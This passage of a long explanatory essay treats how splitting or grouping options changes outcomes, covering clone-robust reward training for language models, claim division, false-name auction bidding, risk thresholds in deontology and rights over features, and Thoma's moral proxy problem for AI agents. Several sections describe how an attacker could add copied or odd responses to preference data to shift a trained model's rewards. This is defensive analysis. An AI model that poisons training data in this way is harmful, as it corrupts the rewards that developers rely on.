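|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| *b* | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| *c* | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Averaging over the annotators gives each response's chance of winning each comparison. A response's score is the sum of these chances, counting a comparison with itself as 50%.

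| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Score | Score after an exact copy of *c* joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 64% | 45% | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| *b* | 36% | 50% | 64% | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| *c* | 55% | 36% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy adds 0.64 to *b*'s score but only 0.45 to *a*'s, so *b* overtakes *a*. Someone who wanted *b* to win could therefore copy an answer that *b* beats easily, without changing *b*.

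According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce annotators' choices to a majority verdict for each pair of responses. Reward training then ranks responses by how many pairs they win. Adding a copy of *c* still changes the ranking in this example. A majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so each response starts with one win, and the copy gives *b* a second.

### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

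Developers can merge exact copies of a response before training, but this misses most paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define *approximate clones* as responses that lie close together in a space, such as the space of *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. They assume that an annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the responses.

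A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the new response a reward within δ of the original's. The definition applies when the recorded win rates match those of the whole population. The standard method fails this test even with an exact copy, as the example shows.

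Their *weighted estimator* gives each response *y* a weight *w(y)*, equal to the share of the whole space that lies closer to *y* than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. The resulting rewards rank responses by a weighted average:

weighted win rate of *x* = Σ *w(y)* × P(*x* preferred to *y*), summed over all responses *y*.

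If *c* and its copy share the weight that *c* had alone, *a* stays ahead of *b*.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this estimator is robust to approximate clones. Their proof turns the old training problem into the new one in three steps:

1. Adjust the weights to those of the longer list, counting the copy's weight as the original's. A nearby copy takes little weight from other responses, so the rewards change only slightly.
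2. Add the copy and give it exactly the original's win rates. The two then have equal rewards, and no other reward changes.
3. Replace those win rates with the copy's own. They are almost the same, because annotators value nearby responses similarly.

The total change is at most proportional to the square root of the distance between the copy and the original, so halving this limit requires a quarter of the distance. The limit also loosens as the smallest weight shrinks, which makes the guarantee weaker for many copies than for one.

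The theorem limits how much rewards can change, but a small change can still reverse a close ranking, and further training can magnify the difference. In the standard idealized account, a trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the training. If β is 20 and two responses started out equally probable, a reward lead of 0.05 makes the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as probable as the other. If adding a copy turned this lead into a deficit of 0.05, the other response would be about 2.7 times as probable instead.

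### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on responses to one request, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and it also simulated the annotators. The annotators' preferences followed the pattern in the theoretical example, with romance as *a*, art as *b* and food as *c*.

The original dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on these three topics. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the expected share of descriptions about food or restaurants from a third to a half. The researchers then trained neural networks on the embeddings of the descriptions.

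With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. With the weighted method, the average rewards for the three topics hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the failure can occur with neural networks and near copies as well as with exact formulas. It doesn't show how often the failure occurs, because the researchers chose preferences that make it likely and forced the descriptions into separate topics. They acknowledge that ordinary answers about Paris might be more balanced.

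*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives some evidence of how common clones are. In each of 2,581 votes, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize the group's opinions. Two of the statements were perfect clones in 36.5% of the votes. Random rankings would produce clones in 17.3%, so chance explains much of that figure but not all. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, there were no perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates.

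### Who decides what counts as similar?

The weighted method needs a measure of distance, and the choice of measure matters. For example, "take 500 mg" and "take 5,000 mg" might have similar embeddings, but a doctor would value them very differently. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, because of the theorem, designers don't need to detect duplicates but do need to specify which responses count as close.

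The weights can also behave oddly. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square, first with responses at three corners and then with a near copy of one response added.

| | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Near copy at (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | |
| Weights after | 34% | 24% | 2.5% | 39.5% |

The original and its copy have a combined weight of 42%, not much more than the 37.5% the original had alone. The copy has nearly all of that weight because it is closer than the original to most of the square. An exact copy would have received half the combined weight.

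Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to such jumps. The jumps do little harm when the comparisons are honest, since the copy and the original win about equally often. But an attacker who controlled the comparisons involving the copy could use it to displace the original's genuine data.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose different weights. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each item, and each point in a ball counts as one vote, split equally among the items within that radius of the point. Suppose two items lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the radius is 1, so each has a weight of 50%. If a near copy is added at 10.1, the item at 0 keeps 48.8% and the other two get 25.6% each. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that near copies always get similar weights and that adding one hardly affects distant items. But the radius determines what counts as a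 copy. With a radius of 0.04, the balls in this example would not overlap, and each item would get a third.

Neither method protects against an answer that resembles nothing else. In the square, a nonsensical response at the empty corner would get a weight of 25% under the method of Procaccia and colleagues. Someone could write an odd answer that a favoured response beats by a wider margin than its rivals do, and the method would give that answer more weight because it is odd.

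Defining closeness by how people vote leads to a harder limit. Delemazure asks what happens when only a few voters rank an outsider between two candidates, as in this election with 101 voters:

- 50 voters rank *a*, then *b*, then *c*.
- 50 voters rank *c*, then *b*, then *a*.
- One voter ranks *a*, then *c*, then *b*.

Only the last voter ranks *c* between *a* and *b*, and nobody ranks *a* between *b* and *c*. If *a* wins, *b* should win when *a* withdraws, but *c* beats *b* by 51 to 50. If *b* or *c* wins, *c* should win when *b* withdraws, but *a* beats *c* by 51 to 50. So every rule that follows the majority when two candidates remain must fail for some near clones, however few voters separate them. This doesn't contradict the theorem about rewards, which allows the leader to change when the lead is narrow.

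Delemazure also tried a weaker condition, requiring only that at least one of the two near clones can withdraw without affecting whether the pair or an outsider wins. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs also fail this condition. They still did better than Borda in the votes on AI-written statements, where Delemazure removed candidates from pairs that at most one voter in five had separated. The outcome stayed the same for 85% of pairs under instant-runoff voting, 83% under ranked pairs and 71% under Borda.

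Another approach, the *maximal lottery*, avoids reward scores. It picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Exact copies don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, no matter how close they are. For example, if one response beats all the others and someone adds a near copy that 50.1% of people prefer to it, all the probability moves to the copy. The change in this example is harmless because users receive almost the same answer.

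### Splitting a claim

A claimant can also split a claim with someone else. Suppose two people with valid claims of 40 and 80 must share 60. An *equal-awards rule* gives everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim. A *proportional rule* pays the same fraction of every claim. An *equal-losses rule* subtracts the same amount from every claim, up to the size of the claim. The person with the larger claim can transfer half of it to a relative, which makes three claims of 40.

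| | Awards for claims of 40 and 80 | Awards for three claims of 40 | Gain from splitting the larger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 30 and 30 | 20 each | 10 |
| Proportional | 20 and 40 | 20 each | 0 |
| Equal losses | 10 and 50 | 20 each | −10 |

Claimants gain by splitting their claims under equal awards and by merging them under equal losses. Under equal awards, the first claimant can respond to a split by splitting too. If both divide their claims into units of 1, there are 120 claims that each receive 0.5, so the two claimants get 20 and 40. Unlimited splitting therefore turns equal awards into proportional shares.

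The economist Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is special in this respect, and Youngsub Chun (1988) and María Angeles de Frutos (1999) later proved related results. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns rules that work for any number of claimants, distribute exactly the amount available and never give anyone a negative award or more than their claim. If merging or splitting claims never changes the combined award of the people involved, the rule must be proportional. The proof is short:

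1. Merge all of one claimant's rivals. Their combined award stays the same, so the claimant's does too. The award therefore doesn't depend on how the rivals are divided.
2. Let someone with a claim of zero, who receives nothing, take over another person's whole claim. Their combined award stays the same, so the claimant's identity doesn't matter either.
3. Merge claims of *x* and *y*. The award for *x* + *y* must equal the award for *x* plus the award for *y*, so a claim twice as large gets twice as much.
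4. Since no award is negative, a larger claim never gets less than a smaller one. This extends step 3 to claims of every size, so each unit of claim receives the same amount.

The proportional rule protects only against dividing genuine claims, so someone still has to check that the claims are real. If the person owed 80 adds a forged claim for 40, their share rises from 40 to 45.

### Bargaining together and bidding apart

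A similar problem arises in bargaining, as the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. Under the *Nash bargaining solution*, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Three people who must agree on how to divide 60, and who get nothing if they fail to agree, receive 20 each. If two of them appoint a joint negotiator who counts as one party, the division becomes 30 and 30, so each member of the pair gets 15. This is called the *joint-bargaining paradox* because the pair receives 30 instead of 40, although people usually expect negotiating together to strengthen their position.

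The pair loses because each member had a separate veto and the negotiator has only one. A weighted version of the solution removes the paradox by maximizing the pair's gain squared times the third person's gain, which again gives the pair 40 and the third person 20. But the same weighting would be a mistake for a company that sent two subsidiaries to negotiate.

Online auctions make this kind of division especially easy because one bidder can use several accounts. Suppose an auctioneer sells two items under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* rule, which charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. One bidder values the items at 6 and 5, and a rival values the pair at 8 but has no use for either item alone. If the first bidder bids honestly under one name, they win both items and pay 8, the value the rival loses.

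If the bidder uses a separate name for each item, the account bidding 6 pays only 3, the difference between the 8 that the others could get without it and the 5 that the second account gets with it. By the same reasoning, the account bidding 5 pays 2. The bidder gets both items for 5 instead of 8.

Someone who values the pair at 1 could even beat a rival who values it more, by bidding 9 for each item under a different name. They could win both items and pay nothing, because each account's bid makes it look as though the rival would have lost even without the other account. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction of this kind can both remove the incentive to use false names and always give the items to the bidders who value them most.

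### When more parties deserve more weight

A rule that ignores splitting can be unfair when the new party has a real claim, as Carol did. For example, a relief fund that owes every household a basic payment should pay out more when a second household registers. Paying in proportion to financial losses would prevent people from gaining by splitting a claim, but most of the money could go to the household that had owned the most. If the fund instead pays per household, the theorem on claims implies that someone could gain by registering one household as two. The fund then needs to verify households, because no formula can distinguish a real second household from one household registered twice.

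A useful test is whether the additional party would still have a claim of its own if the rule gave it no advantage. A subsidiary that exists only to get another seat would have no such claim. Members of a bargaining pair keep their separate interests when they share a negotiator, so counting them as two parties is fair.

Candidates and draft answers are options, which have no claims. Still, if a hundred residents independently submit the same proposal, the number of copies is evidence of support for it. But once those residents vote, their ballots record that support, and giving the duplicate proposals extra weight would count it twice.

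The test is harder to apply when software acts for the claimants. One owner can start a thousand agents at little cost, so a rule that gives each agent a share needs a reliable way to count the owners.

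## Rights, risk thresholds and the counting of acts

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish people for crimes they did not commit, whatever good it might do. A judge who accepts this ban must not punish a defendant who is certainly innocent. But judges convict people who are only very probably guilty, so they also need to know what the ban requires when an act might violate a right. Under most of the proposed answers, whether the risk is permissible depends on what counts as one act.

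### Three answers to a probable violation

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers open to an *absolutist*, meaning someone who holds that no amount of good can justify a violation:

- *No risk is allowed.* Almost every act has some chance of violating a right. Anyone may have made a promise and forgotten it, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would forbid everything. Courts could never convict anyone.
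- *Any risk short of certainty is allowed if the benefits are large enough.* Almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply.
- *There is a risk threshold, t.* The rule forbids any act with a risk above *t*, as the water agent's 5% limit did, but enough good can justify a smaller risk.

The threshold is the natural compromise, but it seems arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks what could make 0.1% the right limit rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. Huemer's main objection is that the threshold conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other, then performing both is permissible.

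The words "whether or not" are essential. Suppose a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but cutting both will set it off. Each cut is permissible only if the officer leaves the other wire alone, so the principle does not apply.

### Two skiers and two artists

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 how a threshold violates the principle. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a marksman shoots the skier. The marksman believes it is right to kill a deliberate attacker and always wrong to kill someone who poses a threat innocently, but can't tell whether each skier is an attacker or an innocent threat.

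If each skier has an independent probability *p* of being innocent, the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*².

With *p* = 8% and a threshold of 10%, the marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both, because the combined risk is 15.4%. This conflict arises whenever *p* is between about 5.1% and 10%. With smaller risks, it takes more acts to arise. At 1% per act, ten acts have a combined risk of 9.6%, and eleven have 10.5%. The same conflict arose with the water agent's two valve closures.

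Jackson and Smith offer a case against judging each of the marksman's shots separately and ignoring the total risk. They suppose that a single bullet could pass through both skiers. That shot is clearly one act, with a risk of 15.4%, so the rule forbids it. Judging shots separately would then make it permissible to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

Rules that require an act instead of forbidding one have the reverse problem. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who accepts this view. Two struggling artists each need $10,000 to continue working, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. The donor could instead use the money to greatly improve the lives of many poor people.

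Suppose the threshold is 20% and each artist has an independent 19% chance of producing a masterpiece. A single gift of $20,000 split equally between two artists has a 34.4% chance of producing at least one, so no benefit to the poor can outweigh it. If the donor treats the same money as two separate gifts of $10,000, each gift has only a 19% chance, so the donor should make neither and help the poor instead.

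Huemer's own solution is to give a violation a large but finite weight, *W*, so that a risk of *p* counts as *p* × *W*. Two 4% risks then weigh 0.08*W* whether the agent lists them together or separately. If the benefit of each act exceeds 0.04*W* and the benefits are additive, the rule permits the two acts together as well as separately. This works for the same reason that splitting a state doesn't change expected value. However, a large enough benefit could then justify a violation that is certain to occur, which absolutists deny.

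### Adding up a whole sequence

An absolutist could apply the threshold to everything the agent does, taken together, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk and makes shooting the second impermissible. The two acts are then no longer independent, and the case no longer violates the principle about two rights.

This seems reasonable for two shots but not for a court system. Huemer considers a policy of convicting only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 5% and every convicted defendant has a 0.005% chance of innocence, the chance that at least one of them is innocent passes 5% at the 1,026th conviction. Any large society would have to stop punishing crime or demand almost complete certainty.

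It is also unclear whose acts belong in the total. If it includes every jury's convictions, the standard of proof rises with each trial in the country. If each jury counts only its own, defendants face different standards. A jury with no earlier convictions could convict at 95% certainty, but one that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%, because 0.96 × 0.99 is just over 0.95.

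Patrick Hawley proposed a version with two steps: eliminate every option whose risk is above the threshold, then choose the best of what remains. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) gives a case in which the first step eliminates every option. A doctor must treat thirty patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance with drug B. The wrong drug will harm the patient. Giving everyone drug A has only a 4% chance of harming nobody (0.9³⁰), so even a lax threshold of 95% eliminates it. Every other combination is even more likely to harm someone, so the rule eliminates those too, although drug A is plainly the best choice for each patient.

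### One threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) reply that risks to different people should not be added together. Rights belong to individuals, and no one has a right that "somebody or other" not be harmed. On their view, an agent must keep the risk to each person below the threshold. Each skier has an 8% chance of being wrongfully killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Courts can also keep operating, since each defendant's risk of wrongful conviction can be small even when the system is nearly certain to convict some innocent people.

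But applying the threshold to each risk separately lets an agent make a violation almost certain by spreading the risk. Under a 5% threshold, someone could impose an independent 4% risk on each of 100 people. Each risk is below the threshold, but the probability of at least one violation is 98.3%. Huemer gives a more extreme example with a threshold of 10%. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took.

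| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 50 | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 | Allowed |

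If the soldier could choose only between shooting the brother and destroying a city, the rule would require destroying the city. With a hundred cities on the list, each inhabitant's risk would fall to 1%, but a million people would still die.

The result also depends on how the agent identifies the people at risk. Lee-Stronach distinguishes duties to particular people from duties to people in general, whoever they are. Each named inhabitant has a 10% chance of dying, but "whoever lives in the chosen city" is certain to die. "The least advantaged" was ambiguous in the same way in Broome's example of India. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch need the reading on which duties are owed to particular people, because the other reading would bring back the total they reject.

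Even with that reading, the original problem returns when several risks fall on one person. In Lee-Stronach's example, a patient has three life-threatening conditions, and the doctor can treat each with a different drug. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming the patient, each falls below a 5% threshold, but the three together carry an 11.5% risk and exceed it. The doctor must again decide whether the treatment is one act or three. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer than those with many different victims, and that some progress has been made. Still, a family doctor or a bank deals with the same people for years, so the risks to each person can add up.

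### Limiting the ban to what the agent intends

Some absolutists forbid only *intended* harm to innocent people and allow harm that is a foreseen side effect. This is the *doctrine of double effect*, which many people use to explain why a pilot may bomb a munitions factory near houses but may not bomb the houses to spread terror. An agent who knows its own intentions could be sure of obeying a ban that covers only intended harm.

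Huemer objects that uncertainty about the victim remains. Suppose the terror bomber says he didn't intend to harm *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Defenders of the doctrine would reply that he intended to harm people he had good reason to think were innocent. But then they must say how probable a target's innocence has to be, and they have the same three answers to choose from.

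Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, accepts that probability matters but denies that a rule must multiply it by the value of an outcome. He considers a driver who is taking food to a famine-stricken town and could save time by crossing farmland where children play. Crossing is wrong if children are likely to be there, but it may be required during the harvest, when adults strictly keep them away. In his view, prohibitions apply mainly to intentional acts, and risk changes which act a person is performing. Driving across a field that might have children in it is a different act from killing a child, so we shouldn't treat it as a 1% or 10% instance of killing.

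An agent who follows this approach has no percentages to add up. But the approach depends even more on how we describe acts, because someone must still decide whether firing one bullet at two skiers is one intentional act or two.

### A threshold derived from dominance

Tarsney argues in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a numerical threshold follows from principles absolutists already accept. If it does, the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary would lose much of its force. His argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

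In one example, someone has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. An absolutist holds that keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and that breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom.

| | Promised | Did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | Best possible | 5 |
| Go to the game | Worst possible | 20 |

If there is a 50% chance that the promise was made, painting and the game each have a 50% chance of a value of at least 20. Painting is certain to reach at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of doing so. Painting also has a 50% chance of the best possible result, which the game cannot produce, so painting dominates. If the chance of a promise is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20, painting has only a 49% chance, and neither option dominates. Painting therefore dominates only if the chance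 of a promise is at least 50%.

The threshold can be lower when the alternative is also uncertain. If the home team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worth −10, painting dominates once the chance of a promise reaches 40%.

The argument has two premises. One is that a rational agent never chooses a stochastically dominated option, which is hard to dispute. The other is that fulfilling a moral duty ranks above every other result and violating one ranks below, and the threshold depends on this premise more than it first appears to. If keeping the promise were worth only 5, the game would have the better chance of reaching 20 at any probability of a promise below 1, and there would be no threshold. Applied to a ban on killing, this premise would give an agent the best possible score just for not killing an innocent person. Tarsney notes that the agent need not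 rank keeping a promise at the top *and* breaking one at the bottom if it is also uncertain about enough other things that affect the value of its options.

The threshold is also very lenient, since a judge could accept a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The same limit applies to telling a white lie. Tarsney treats 50% as a minimum standard and leaves room for stricter principles, but he admits that making the limit vary with the seriousness of the wrong pushes absolutists back towards expected-value reasoning.

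### One bullet, two choices

Tarsney adds a principle he calls *Minimalism* because stochastic dominance does not determine how many acts there are. Under Minimalism, the agent applies the threshold only to simple choices, and a combination of choices is permissible if each of them is. He argues that this fits absolutism. An absolutist may not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, which suggests that absolutism applies to each choice as it arises rather than to the whole series.

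He counts choices by what the agent can control independently, not by physical movements. The marksman controls whether the first skier dies and whether the second dies, which makes two choices even if one bullet carries out both.

The cost appears when the marksman can only kill both skiers or neither. There is now a single choice with a risk of 15.4%, which the rule forbids. Killing both with one bullet is therefore permissible only if the marksman could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this conclusion extremely counterintuitive, and he concedes that he has no worked-out theory of how to count choices. He thinks absolutists must accept something at least as strange, because a series of small steps leads from a risk that almost everyone allows to an act that every absolutist forbids:

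1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each run such a risk, with different victims and different people saved.
3. One person may do so a thousand times in the course of a life.
4. That person may run all the risks at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. They may press a master button that has the same effect.
6. They may press the master button even if the separate buttons don't exist.
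7. They may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. They may press it knowing the names of the ten.

From the second step on, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is at least about 99.996%. An absolutist has to draw the line at some step, and every choice makes a moral difference depend on something that seems irrelevant. Tarsney would draw it at the sixth step, where the separate buttons disappear. But then whoever designs the controls has some power over what is permissible. An engineer who replaced a thousand switches with one would turn a permitted set of risks into a forbidden act without changing anyone's chance of dying.

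### Priorities and ignored possibilities

Lee-Stronach thinks the problem comes from bans that apply whatever the alternatives are. Suppose a rule forbids a drug in every situation because it might kill the patient. The rule still forbids the drug when the only other treatment is certain to kill the patient, even though the drug is then the dominant option, meaning that it is never worse than the alternative and might be better. He proves that if a rule of this kind gives a verdict on every act and forbids at least one act that is not certain to be a violation, it must sometimes forbid a dominant option.

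His alternative gives rights *lexical priority*. The agent chooses the option with the best expected result for the more important consideration and uses the less important one only to break ties. Suppose an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers but might kill pedestrians. On an invented safety scale, pedestrians' carelessness would cause a loss of 1,000 units at the higher limit and 2 at the current one. But the higher limit would make people more alert, reducing the chance of carelessness from 45% to 0.1%. The expected loss is 1 unit at the higher limit and 0.9 at the current one, so the official must keep the current limit, however much passengers would enjoy the change.

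To avoid giving so much weight to a 0.1% chance, Lee-Stronach lets the official ignore a state whose odds relative to the most probable state are below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, the official ignores the possibility of carelessness at the higher limit and raises the limit. In his view, the right cut-off varies by case. It is the one that would best serve the prioritized value if the agent followed it as a rule, given the stakes and the agent's limited time and evidence.

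The counting problem now concerns states. Suppose the cut-off is 1 to 20 and the higher limit would have these effects:

| List by period | Probability | Single risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 91% | Always careful | 91% |
| Careless only at weekends | 4%, ignored | Careless at some time | 9%, counted |
| Careless only on weekdays | 4%, ignored | | |
| Always careless | 1%, ignored | | |

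Lee-Stronach answers that the moral theory must determine the list. The list should separate the periods if the official owes protection to particular groups, such as children who are out at weekends, but not if all that matters is whether anyone dies. Either list gives consistent verdicts, so this is a fair reply to the charge of contradiction. It also fits the idea that a list should include whatever is relevant to the choice. But it means that the threshold can't be applied until someone settles a substantive moral question that it was not designed to answer.

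An agent can also end up ignoring a serious risk because its list divides the risk into small parts, as in Barrington's missile cases, and using odds doesn't prevent this. If an act has a 40% chance of being safe and forty ways of killing someone, each with a probability of 1.5%, every dangerous state falls below the cut-off of 1 to 20, so the agent would ignore a 60% chance of a death.

Barrington's own proposal, *filtered maximization*, assigns each outcome a "duty value", removes every act whose expected duty value is too low, and then maximizes ordinary expected value among the rest. Splitting a state can't change which acts are removed, because the filter uses an expected value, but in this basic form splitting an act still can. If a violation has a duty value of −1 and the limit is −0.05, two acts that each carry a 4% risk pass separately at −0.04 but fail at −0.08 when counted as one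 act.

Another approach keeps ordinary expected value but caps the total value of the lesser good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved could justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough of them could justify an act with just under a 10% chance of doing so.

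Here the agent must decide whether the benefits of earlier acts count towards the cap. Lee-Stronach imagines a donor who has given $1,000 to cure headaches and now has another $1,000 to give. Giving it to a second charity would have a 1% chance of saving a life, and that chance is worth 0.1 on his scale. Curing more headaches is worth about 5 if the donor starts counting afresh, but only about 0.001 if the first gift has used up nearly all of the capped value. Starting afresh every time would also make a donation worth more in monthly instalments than in a single payment. Lee-Stronach suggests counting acts together when each is a choice between the competing claims of the same people, so the second gift should go towards saving the life. He offers this only as a sketch, and it again makes the verdict depend on who has a claim.

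### Rights over features of an outcome

Rights can depend on how we divide a situation even when nothing is uncertain. Many rights give a person control over one feature of the world, such as what they read or wear, and leave the other features to other people. To apply such a right, we must first divide each outcome into features.

In 1970 Amartya Sen used an example with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. Three reasonable judgements then form a cycle:

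- Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, because Prude has a right not to read it.
- Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, because Lewd has a right to read it.
- Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both of them prefer that.

Sen concluded that even minimal respect for rights can conflict with the *Pareto principle*, which requires a society to prefer whatever everyone prefers. The last comparison, between Prude reading the book and Lewd reading it, involves two features, whether Prude reads and whether Lewd reads, so neither person has a right to settle it and the Pareto principle determines the ranking. If we instead treat "where the copy goes" as one feature that belongs to the book's owner, the owner decides among all three outcomes and there is no cycle.

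In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard found that rights can conflict with one another without any help from the Pareto principle. In a simple version of his example, Ann and Bob each wear a white or a blue shirt, and each has a right to choose their own. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Bob wants them to differ. Each right settles two comparisons:

1. If Bob wears white, Ann prefers white. So both in white is better than Ann in blue and Bob in white.
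2. If Ann wears blue, Bob prefers white. So Ann in blue and Bob in white is better than both in blue.
3. If Bob wears blue, Ann prefers blue. So both in blue is better than Ann in white and Bob in blue.
4. If Ann wears white, Bob prefers blue. So Ann in white and Bob in blue is better than both in white.

The judgements form a cycle, so every outcome is worse than some other. But the same four outcomes can be divided differently, because each can be identified by whether the shirts match and the colour of either Ann's or Bob's shirt.

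| Features | Ann's right | Bob's right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's colour, Bob's colour | Her colour | His colour | A cycle |
| Match or not, Bob's colour | Whether they match | His colour | The shirts match |
| Ann's colour, match or not | Her colour | Whether they match | The shirts differ |

In the second row, Ann's right covers the same comparisons as before, because changing whether the shirts match while Bob's colour stays fixed means changing Ann's shirt. Bob's right has changed, because changing his colour while the shirts still match means changing both shirts. He now decides between both people in white and both in blue. He doesn't care which, so the cycle disappears. In the third row, Bob gets his way for the same reason.

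Gibbard proposed recognizing a person's right over a feature only when their preference about it is unconditional. Ann's preference for white depends on what Bob wears, so she would lose her claim and the cycle would end. But whether a preference is unconditional depends on how the situation is divided into features. Whatever colour Bob wears, Ann wants the shirts to match, so under the second division her preference is unconditional and she keeps her claim. Gibbard also saw that unconditional preferences can still produce Sen's conflict, and he suggested letting people waive a right when using it would leave them no better off.

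A good reason to prefer the ordinary division into Ann's shirt and Bob's shirt is that Ann can change her own shirt without anyone's help, but Bob can't change his colour and keep the shirts matching unless Ann changes too. Robert Nozick drew on a similar idea when he argued that rights fix certain features of the world and leave society to choose among what remains. Later theorists described rights as the moves each person may make, without ranking the results. On this view, Ann and Bob each pick a shirt, and no combination violates anyone's rights.

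This removes Gibbard's cycle, but it works only if we can tell which choices belong to whom. That is easy when people choose their own shirts, but harder when Ann wants to publish a diary that records her meetings with Bob. She can publish it alone, yet doing so also reveals where Bob was. If we treat the diary as a single feature, the decision is Ann's, but if we list each person's movements separately, Bob gets a say over the entries that mention him.

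## One choice or thousands: whose decision an AI agent is making

How an agent groups its acts can matter even when nobody's rights are at stake. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he said he would take a hundred such bets.

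A single bet has a 50% chance of losing money. The package of a hundred bets is appealing because it has an expected gain of $5,000 and loses money only if the colleague wins 33 tosses or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. Samuelson's proof applies to someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the hundred bets could lead to.

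1. After 99 bets, whatever the results, this person would rather not make the hundredth. So 99 bets are better than 100.
2. By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down to none.
3. So the person should refuse the whole package.

The proof doesn't apply to someone who would refuse the bet today but accept it after winning a few thousand dollars. But the colleague's reason was how the loss compared with the gain, not how rich he was. He compared them for a single bet when he considered one, and for the total when he considered a hundred, so his answer depended on how he grouped the bets. Someone who maximized expected dollars would accept either offer, because each bet adds $50 on average.

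### Rescues and lane changes

With AI agents, one person may face the single bet while another faces the package. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) assumes that an agent without moral responsibility acts on behalf of some human. That human could be the user, who would otherwise have made the choice and may face it once in a lifetime, or the designer or regulator, whose decision settles thousands of such choices. Thoma calls the question of whom the agent represents the *moral proxy problem*. The user can refuse the single bet and the designer can accept the package without either being inconsistent.

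In Thoma's first example, an automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. At accident 1, the team would certainly save one person. At accident 2, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. Choosing accident 2 saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 rather than 1, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose accident 1, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

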